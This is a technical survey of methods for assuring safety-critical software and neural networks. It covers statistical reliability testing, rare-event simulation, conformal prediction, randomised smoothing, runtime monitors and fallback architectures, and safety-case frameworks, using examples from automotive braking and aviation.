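In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

They also reject extrapolating from the progress of debugging. As programmers removed the first few bugs from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

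The one exception to this calculation is a system that receives one input a day, which could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Manufacturers can also test a neural network that processes camera images faster than real time by replaying recordings on many computers, but replaying the same pictures adds no information. Each test needs a new scene with a correct label, and a fleet can collect new scenes only by driving.

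Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with an assessor's prior belief. If the assessor starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. A strong prior belief in its reliability would give a higher probability, but that belief must be justified, and a developer's past record is only weak justification. If all ten of a developer's earlier projects met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the next project only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own.

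Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for complex software. They still consider the requirement reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

### Starting from a cautious prior belief

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a few beliefs, then calculates the lowest confidence compatible with them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example in which the assessor is 75% confident, before testing, that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵. The requirement is 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, a good system fails with probability exactly 10⁻⁵ and a bad one with a probability just above 10⁻⁴, where tests have most difficulty exposing it. After n failure-free tests, the confidence that the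 system meets the requirement is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ],

with θ = 0.75, ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴. It reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, so the prior belief saves about a third of the 29,956. For a requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a proportionally stricter ε, the same belief still leaves two billion hours of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies several Bayesian and classical methods to fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, and the required mileage is prohibitive with all of them.

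The method is more useful when tests are correlated. Salako and Zhao add a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, the software either passes every test or fails every test, so 300,000 passes are no more informative than one. If failures are independent, even a good system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per test has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests. So an assessor who gave the extreme case some weight at the start must give it more as the passes accumulate, and confidence in the system eventually falls.

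A long series of passes can mean that the tests were too easy or that the checking procedure missed failures. For example, annotators who miss the same pedestrians as the network would record its failures as passes. A few isolated failures can give more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can trigger failures and the checks can detect them. However, each further failure means that much more testing is needed to support the same reliability claim.

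If the software might contain no faults, confidence reaches a plateau instead of falling. With 70% prior confidence in perfection and 10% in positive correlation, confidence cannot exceed about 87.5%, however long testing continues. Salako and Zhao consider perfection conceivable for a simple reactor protection system but not for software that drives a car.

The most pessimistic prior also depends on the claim being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest probability that software will handle its next m inputs correctly. The prior that gives this lowest probability differs from the most pessimistic prior for a limit on the failure probability, so an assessor who changes the claim has to repeat the calculation.

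### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Ordinary random testing spends nearly all its effort on uneventful cases. With importance sampling, engineers test suspicious cases more often and then correct for having done so. Each result receives the weight

w = probability of the case in normal use / probability of the case in the test.

Suppose one situation in 10,000 belongs to a suspicious region, such as sudden braking at a very short distance, and the system fails in 10% of those. The true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. In 10,000 ordinary tests, engineers would expect 0.1 failures. If they took half of the tests from the suspicious region, they would expect 500 failures, each with a weight of about 0.0002. The weighted total is 0.1, which divided by 10,000 gives the correct 10⁻⁵.

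Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn this estimate into a guaranteed upper limit. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted failure rate in N tests, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. W is 2 if half of the tests follow normal use. They tried the method on a drone and on a cruise control system whose supposedly safe starting states assumed braking at 8 m/s², while the simulated car managed only 3 m/s². For cruise control, the limit approached the true value roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary testing.

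This advantage does not extend to guarantees for very rare failures, even though importance sampling can estimate their probability well with few simulations. In the example with 10,000 tests, the estimate is 10⁻⁵, but the guaranteed limit at 95% confidence is about 1.7 × 10⁻³. Ordinary testing with no failures would give a lower limit, 3 × 10⁻⁴. The difference comes from the last term of the formula, which allows for failures that the search missed outside the suspicious region, where they would have a weight of almost 2. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, this term alone requires 17 billion simulations.

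*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a sequence of more frequent ones. Engineers might first estimate how often a car comes within five metres of a pedestrian, then how often those cases lead to a gap below two metres, and so on until a collision. Nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁹, and each step may need only a few thousand simulations. The method works best when near misses lead gradually to collisions, which is not the case if a network suddenly fails to recognise a pedestrian in a costume.

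Both methods measure failures in the simulator. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article about the importance sampling work, states that the guarantee depends on how well the simulator reflects the real system and on whether the assumed operating conditions are right. The effect of the first assumption is easy to calculate:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulation shows none).

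To estimate the last term, engineers have to repeat simulated cases with the real car. If 3,000 such comparisons reveal no failures that the simulator missed, the term is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. A simulated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ then supports a claim of only about 10⁻³ for the real car, unless the engineers have other evidence that the simulator is accurate.

### Conformal prediction

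Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Engineers first set aside a calibration set of n labelled examples that they did not use for training. They give each example a score that measures how badly the correct label fits the network's output, such as 1 minus the probability the network assigns to that label. The threshold q is the score with rank

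k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in ascending order, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new picture, the device reports every label with a score of at most q.

With 999 calibration pictures and α = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest score. If q is 0.93, the device reports every label that the network gives a probability of at least 7%, and the braking program can treat "pedestrian" as possible whenever that label appears. The guarantee holds if the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, and so has at least a 99% probability of being among the lowest 990. This is true however bad the network is, but a bad network produces larger sets of labels, which make the car brake needlessly.

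The 99% is an average over all pictures. If 5% of pictures contain a pedestrian, the device could omit "pedestrian" from a fifth of those and still achieve 99% coverage. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating separately on pictures that contain pedestrians, but if 1% of those pedestrians carry umbrellas, the device may still miss every one of them. Calibrating separately for pedestrians with umbrellas leaves the same problem within that smaller group, and no finite calibration set can provide a separate guarantee for every possible picture.

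The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. With 999 calibration pictures, the actual coverage is typically about 0.3 percentage points above or below 99%. For a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, the method needs at least 9,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the required rank k exceeds n and the device has to report every label.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for an individual picture, but about robustness instead of correctness. The device adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and reports the most frequent answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the top answer has a probability of at least p, that answer cannot change for any alteration of the picture smaller than

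R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.32.

R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of this size could alter one colour value by 0.32 or, if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, every value by about 0.0008, a fifth of one step on the usual 0–255 scale. Unlike the verifiers described earlier, the method works for networks of any size, but the changes its guarantee covers are again far smaller than those on a real street.

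The device can only use sampling to estimate p, the probability that the network gives its most common answer for a noisy copy of the picture. If the network gives the same answer for 92% of the copies, the device needs roughly 2,000 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9. At 10 milliseconds per inference, that takes 20 seconds, while the camera delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds. Running the samples in advance on a large computer does not solve the problem, because the guarantee applies only to the classifier that takes the majority answer over noisy copies, and a device that runs the network once per picture is using a different classifier.

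### Bounds from learning theory

A generalisation bound limits the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. The simplest version applies to any training method that chooses from a finite number M of possible networks. With confidence 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where n is the number of training examples. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln M is about 5.5 million. With 100,000 training pictures, the square root is about 5.3. The formula therefore limits the error rate to 530%, which says nothing. Reducing the term to 1% would take 28 billion pictures.

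The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced. When the trained network is tested on pictures that played no part in training, the bound only has to hold for that network, so M = 1. With 10,000 independent test pictures, the same formula then gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points. More refined bounds use properties of the trained weights or of the training algorithm, but they are often loose for large networks too.

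The MLEAP project tested several of these bounds on its three aviation use cases. EASA's summary of the project reports precise bounds for moderately sized networks and inconclusive ones for deep networks. Some measures based on weight size gave better values to networks that generalised worse. The project recommends supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction.

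If a task has a finite list of inputs, developers can test all of them instead of relying on statistics. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for two simplified collision avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They compared each network with the original lookup table at every grid point and stored the inputs it got wrong in a small table, which the device checks first. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the data. The combined system was always right on the grid and needed nearly a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times less for vertical ones. The guarantee covers only the grid points, but an aircraft's real position usually lies between them. This approach also wouldn't work for camera images, because nobody can list all the possible ones.

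### Recent proposals for a statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the disturbances a system must withstand. The developer then applies RoMA, a sampling method that alters a picture at random many times and each time records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate the probability that the confidence in a wrong label exceeds a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures of one category and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

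On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. This is good evidence that RoMA is accurate for failure probabilities of a few per cent. But Levy and Perl set a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for an emergency braking camera and report no measurements for that case.

Their proposed procedure could not support such a limit in practice. Hoeffding's inequality requires

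n = ln(1/α)/(2t²)

samples for a margin of t. For t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ pictures, while failure-free testing would need 4.6 billion. The normal distribution does not help either. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six standard deviations, while 1,000 samples usually reach little more than three, so the result depends on the assumed tail, as it does for execution times.

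The procedure also compares a failure limit per hour with a failure probability per picture. At 108,000 pictures an hour, a failure rate of one in 10⁹ pictures would produce about one failure every 9,300 hours. Finally, the procedure samples only pictures that the network classifies correctly before the alteration, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in the original picture does not count against the certificate.

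Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine probability with proof in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They divide the input space into regions, prove some safe and others unsafe, and add up the probabilities in each group. If the proved safe regions contain 99.98% of the probability and the unsafe ones 0.005%, the failure probability lies between 0.005% and 0.02%. These bounds have no sampling error, but they require a formula for the distribution of inputs. Engineers may have one for sensor noise, but they do not have one for street scenes.

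*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) argues that developers should generally aim to prove a limit on the probability of failure rather than complete safety. It offers a roadmap but no certified system.

### When the road differs from the test

Nearly all of these guarantees assume that inputs in use follow the same distribution as in the test. If d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, then

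failure probability in use ≤ failure probability in the test distribution + d.

Suppose a network has passed 29,956 independent tests, which supports an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on its failure probability. If one road scene in 1,000 is of a kind absent from the test distribution, the limit rises to 1.1 × 10⁻³. To support a limit of 10⁻⁹, a manufacturer would have to show that fewer than one scene in a billion is of such a kind, which no test on the existing data can do.

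Importance sampling depends on the assumed frequency of each case in normal use. Conformal prediction needs calibration data from the same source as the data the system will see in use, and generalisation bounds need training data from that source. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their certificate becomes invalid if the environment changes materially. Randomised smoothing partly avoids this dependence because its guarantee for an image holds wherever the image comes from, but the model's answer for that image may still be wrong.

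Engineers can reweight test results to correct for a known change, such as more frequent snow, but reweighting cannot correct for conditions missing from the data.

The system can also change the conditions it operates in. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies a model that decides which possible faults in a power grid need a full safety calculation. A conformal threshold set on past data fails when a learned controller pushes the grid into more stressed states, where the same score means a higher risk. A braking system could have a similar effect if drivers who trust it follow other cars more closely. The paper proposes using the model only to choose what to check and basing the safety claim on the full calculations. This works for a power grid because engineers can calculate the correct answer, but the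 braking camera has no such reference.

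## Runtime monitors and fallback systems

Engineers can add a runtime monitor to protect a system in conditions its tests did not cover. The monitor is a separate component that checks the system during operation and triggers a fallback when it detects a problem. Its value depends on what it can check. A monitor that compares a vehicle's distance and speed with a proven limit can guarantee safety whatever the neural network does, but one that looks for signs of error in a camera image will miss some errors.

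### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified high-performance controller with a simple controller proved safe, and a monitor switches control between them. The name dates from 1998, and Sha described the principle in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*.

Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse vehicle towards a wall at 5 m/s, and the safe controller can only brake, at 2.5 m/s². The vehicle needs 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 5 metres to stop once it starts braking. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the network could keep accelerating the vehicle for 0.3 seconds. At 2 m/s², the vehicle would travel 1.6 metres in that time and reach 5.6 m/s, from which it needs another 6.3 metres to stop. The switching distance, at which the monitor hands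 over to the safe controller, therefore has to be at least 7.9 metres. With a switching distance of 5 metres, the vehicle could hit the wall at 3.8 m/s.

At every check, the monitor does the following:

1. It reads the current state from the sensors.
2. It calculates every state the system could reach before the safe controller can take effect, whatever the network commands.
3. If the safe controller could recover from all of these states, the network stays in control.
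4. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

The guarantee depends on a set S of safe states that the system never leaves once the safe controller is in charge. For the vehicle, S contains every combination of distance and speed from which braking prevents a collision. Let R(x, T) be the set of all states reachable from x within time T, where T is the interval between checks plus the switching delay. The network may stay in control only if

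R(x, T) ⊆ S.

If this holds at the first check, the system stays in S for any network, even one that outputs random commands. The proof requires no information about the network's weights or training data, but it does assume correct sensor readings, a working fallback and a correct model of the vehicle. For example, if worn brakes can slow the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², the monitor has to switch at 12 metres.

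*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller need not provide functions equivalent to the network's, so it can be much less capable. But if engineers can prove safety from only a small set of states S, the fallback takes over more often than necessary. For example, a switch based on the robot arm's earlier certificate would intervene needlessly in 60% of the states from which the arm's controller would stay safe. To enlarge the set, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several safe controllers and calculate during operation which one can recover from the current situation. In their tests, the robot stayed safe even when they injected faults.

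### Filters, shields and the aviation standard

A safety filter changes the network's command only as much as necessary, instead of taking over completely. Take the cart from the earlier section, which moves from x to x + u and must stay in [−1, 1]. Its barrier function is V(x) = |x| − 1, and engineers prove offline that a permitted command always exists. With α = 0.5, the filter requires

V(x + u) ≤ 0.5 V(x).

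At x = 0.8, V is −0.2, so the next position must be at most 0.9. If the network commands u = 0.5, the filter reduces it to 0.1. A command of −0.3 passes unchanged.

For complicated systems, the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and sometimes the problem has no solution. If something pushes the cart to 1.3, the condition requires a move of at least 0.15 towards the centre, but the motor can move it only 0.1. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that one published optimisation can become infeasible during operation. Jäger and colleagues add that filters cause chattering, or rapid switching between commands.

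A shield enforces rules about the order of events. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields as monitoring or correcting unsafe actions. A shield for an industrial robot might block all movement from when the safety door opens until an operator presses reset.

Aviation engineers call all these designs run-time assurance. ASTM's standard for them is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that developers cannot certify by traditional methods, but adds that the architecture will not suit every use.

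Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision of the standard, explain its main requirements. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the same assurance level as the function they protect. Every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, developers must add it or prohibit operation at that point. Developers who meet these requirements can update the network after certification with few changes to the approval.

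One example in the standard is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over, and the pilot is a second fallback. In another example, a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot fly over populated areas.

### Monitoring the network itself

The warehouse monitor needs the true distance to the wall. If it gets that distance from a camera network, an error by the network also misleads the monitor. Engineers therefore try to detect when the network itself is unreliable. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor:

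- An ODD monitor uses other sensors, such as satellite positioning, to check whether the system is within its operational design domain. It usually applies fixed rules, so engineers can verify it conventionally.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. A simple version measures properties such as brightness and rejects any image with a value outside the usual range.
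- A model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or outputs. It might reject answers with low confidence, compare several separately trained networks, or raise an alarm when a detected object suddenly disappears.

Researchers tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen before. The third monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections in training, then rejected detections whose values fell outside that range. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

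| Monitor | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The monitors together caught about half of the errors, but the network's outputs on the images they accepted were hardly more reliable than its outputs on all images. The out-of-distribution monitor did little better than chance, since 21% of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 20% of all images. Some rejections by the operational design domain (ODD) monitor are intended even when the network is right, because the system should not operate outside its ODD. Dario and colleagues still conclude that monitors make the system unavailable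 too often for safety-critical use.

The out-of-distribution monitor worked better on damaged images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, while the model-scope monitor caught errors on only 5% of images. But with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the out-of-distribution monitor caught errors on only 6%.

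A network can process an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) therefore trains a monitor to predict when a detector will miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with the output of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two do not match. On ordinary photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of people. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of people in the accepted images, compared with about 65% when each of three established out-of-distribution methods was used instead.

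This is the clearest improvement among these results, but the detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted images. On six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons and bad weather, it found only 34.2% of people on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of the three established methods. The monitor also has to run the large vision model alongside the detector, which many embedded devices cannot do.

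### A monitor in hardware

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor small enough for an embedded device. For each image, the monitor checks eight numbers, including the average brightness, the largest value in one layer and the network's confidence. Each must lie within the normal range for the class the network has chosen. The monitor's circuit makes its decision in two clock cycles and uses an estimated 151 milliwatts. In the prototype, an ordinary processor still calculates the eight numbers, and the two cycles do not include that time.

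The monitor raised false alarms for 1.03% of inferences on undamaged CIFAR-10 images. Its detection rate depended heavily on the kind of problem.

| Problem | Share of inferences flagged |
|---|---|
| Bit flips in 32-bit weights that reduced accuracy by at least 49 percentage points | 66.5–100% |
| Bit flips in 32-bit weights that left accuracy almost unchanged | 1.0–1.1% |
| Severe change in contrast | 76.2% |
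| Severe fog | 15.3% |
| Pictures of house numbers, which the network was not trained on | 13.6% |
| Severe snow | 4.1% |

The monitor is useful against hardware faults that corrupt the stored weights, but it cannot reliably reject unfamiliar pictures. A more complex statistical test that used 232 values instead of eight detected only 5.4% of the pictures of house numbers. Sateesan and Dushku attribute this to difficult but valid pictures, on which the network also has low confidence, so the monitor has trouble telling them from unfamiliar ones.

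Monitors can do much better if invalid inputs differ clearly from valid ones. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, tested a detector meant to reject image sections that contain no runway. They report a recall of 0.964 and a precision of 0.986. They appear to count valid images as positives, because recall rises with a more lenient threshold. On that reading, the detector wrongly rejected 3.6% of valid images, and 1.4% of the images it accepted were invalid. The valid images it rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see.

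### What a monitor does to the failure rate

Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 encounters and a monitor catches 99% of failures. If the monitor is equally good at detecting every type of failure, the remaining failure rate is 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. If half of the failures are of a type that the monitor never detects, the rate is

10⁻³ × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴.

This is fifty times higher, and improving the monitor's performance on the other half makes almost no difference.

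Developers can easily overlook such a gap if they measure the detection rate on failures they know how to produce, such as errors on noisy images. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 99% of naturally occurring failures, they need to test it on 299 of them, and it must catch every one. If one encounter in 1,000 produces a failure, collecting that many takes about 300,000 encounters.

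A monitor is likely to share the network's weaknesses if it learns from the same data or uses the same image. If a pedestrian is invisible in a dark image, a second network given that image will miss them too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor because ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults in learned components. Comparing successive frames also adds less than it seems to. In the landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds.

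False alarms also count toward the budget. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means an alarm every ten seconds on average. If each alarm causes an emergency stop, and one stop in 100,000 leads to an accident, the monitor causes an accident about every 280 hours. A rate per journey or task is therefore more informative than a rate per frame. *RAPT* (2026), which presents a monitor for humanoid robots, measures detection in simulation at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per episode. The monitor takes 1.63 of the 20 milliseconds available for each control step.

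Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames before the monitor raises an alarm. At ten frames a second, if the monitor flags each frame independently with a probability of 1%, requiring two flags in three frames reduces false alarms to about one every eight minutes. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags in six frames would produce one false alarm per 9.2 million inferences, or about one every eleven days at the same frame rate.

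Such rules delay the response, so they suit lasting problems such as corrupted weights better than sudden ones such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. With the four-in-six rule, the monitor has a 93.6% chance of detecting the least conspicuous harmful corruption within twelve frames. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 17 metres in that time. The calculations also assume that frames are independent, but an unusual building that triggers false alarms for three seconds can produce thirty flagged frames in a row, enough to satisfy either rule.

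### Safety nets for lookup tables

A safety net is a table of corrections for a neural network that replaces a lookup table. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for simplified horizontal and vertical versions of ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
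| Correct without the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A worse network would be just as safe at the grid points but would need a larger correction table. On a desktop processor, the horizontal system takes 20 microseconds to produce an answer and the vertical one takes 46. Collision avoidance needs one answer per second.

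The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, but their simplified systems have far fewer grid points. The safety nets store only the best advisory for each point. A plain list with one byte per point would store the same advisories in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets use. A more compact format could reduce the vertical safety net to an estimated 20 MiB. Compression matters more for the full horizontal system, which Christensen and colleagues estimate has 1.2 billion states for each network, but they did not build a safety net that large.

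Between grid points, the device uses the answer for the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates. An earlier safety net avoided this gap by using verifiers to check whole boxes of continuous inputs, but that study covered only fixed aircraft speeds and one value for the time until closest approach.

### Whether a monitor can replace assurance of the network

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that its architecture prevents any unexpected behavior that remains in a network from affecting system safety. If this is right, developers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

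The claim holds for the warehouse vehicle because stopping is safe, conventional sensors can measure distance and speed, and the proof covers every command the network could give. Developers still have to test the network, because a vehicle that stops every few minutes is of little use, but they need much less evidence of usefulness than a safety claim would require.

The argument is much weaker for perception, because a monitor can't use a formula to check whether an image contains a pedestrian, as it can to check a braking distance. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A monitor for vision is therefore usually a learned or statistical component too. Under F3269, it would need the same assurance level as the function it protects, which brings back the problem the monitor was supposed to solve. A monitor trained on the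 network's internal values also makes the network harder to update, because both have to be retrained together.

A different sensor can restore part of the argument. A laser scanner can detect a solid object in the car's path without recognising it as a pedestrian, and a simple program can stop the car before a collision. This protects against missed obstacles, provided the scanner works in the fog and darkness where the camera fails. The scanner does not help with a misread "No Entry" sign, which only a camera can read.

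The claim also depends on a fallback that is safe in every situation. A warehouse vehicle can stop within seconds and a cargo drone can land in an empty field, but a passenger aircraft has to keep flying, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. A person acting as the fallback needs time to take over. If a landing monitor wrongly rejects an image of a very close runway, the pilot loses the guidance just before touchdown, when there is the least time to react.

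## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A proof about the fallback, a timing bound for the chip and a measured miss rate for the network each cover part of the braking system and rest on different assumptions. A safety case joins them into one argument that an assessor can check. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as evidence together with a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context.

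Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the safety case approach to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore made operators assess their own risks and justify their own controls.

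### A small argument for the braking system

A claim is a statement about the system, and an assumption is a claim that the developers accept without further support. The argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. For the braking system, a simplified version might look like this:

- Top claim: while the function is active, the car dangerously misses at most 10⁻⁷ pedestrians per hour.
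- Assumptions: the car meets at most ten pedestrians an hour for whom it might have to brake, and the brakes respond to commands.
- Argument: a dangerous miss can have four causes, and the limits for the four add up to 10⁻⁷.
  - The network misses a pedestrian in four consecutive frames at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Evidence: tests on independent driving sequences.
  - The device gives a wrong or late answer at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Evidence: output comparisons, timing analysis and fault injection.
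  - The function stays active outside its ODD and misses a pedestrian there at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Evidence: tests of the ODD monitor.
  - The conventional braking program fails at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Evidence: conventional software assurance.

Writing the argument down shows that the first limit is its weakest point. At ten encounters an hour, the limit is 6 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter, and demonstrating it would take about 500 million encounters without a failure. The developers therefore need a second sensor or a weaker claim.

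The argument also holds only if there is no fifth cause. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call such a condition a side-claim and want developers to justify it separately. They also distinguish test measurements from the conclusions drawn from them. For example, test results can show directly that a network missed 1% of the pedestrians in the test set, but the claim that it will miss at most 1% on the road requires a further argument that the test set represents road conditions.

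### AMLAS, UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the safety case for a learned component. Each of its six stages ends with an argument based on a template. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a network that detects stop signs.

| Stage | What it must produce, besides the argument | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, environment and component, and safety requirements for the component | Detect signs within 80 m in 95% of frames, with false detections in under 1% |
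| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements, with validation results | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Justified data requirements, three separate data sets, a log of their creation and validation results | Remove German signs that British roads do not have |
| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | Choose the candidate with the best balance of missed and false signs |
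| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests or proofs, and a justification of the verification data | Add pictures of partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | A log of deployment assumptions, a platform specification and validation report, and an integration test plan with results | Repeat the verification on the device after quantisation |

The example shows how easily the second stage can go wrong. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and position errors in one score. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never reports a false one scores 0.90, yet it violates the requirement to detect 95%. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that meeting the threshold implies meeting the original requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. Testing the detector directly against the original requirements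 would avoid the problem.

UL 4600, an American standard, contains criteria for assessing a whole product's safety case. Its third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, so a braking assistant for a human driver falls outside its scope. Developers may choose the form of the case, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk.

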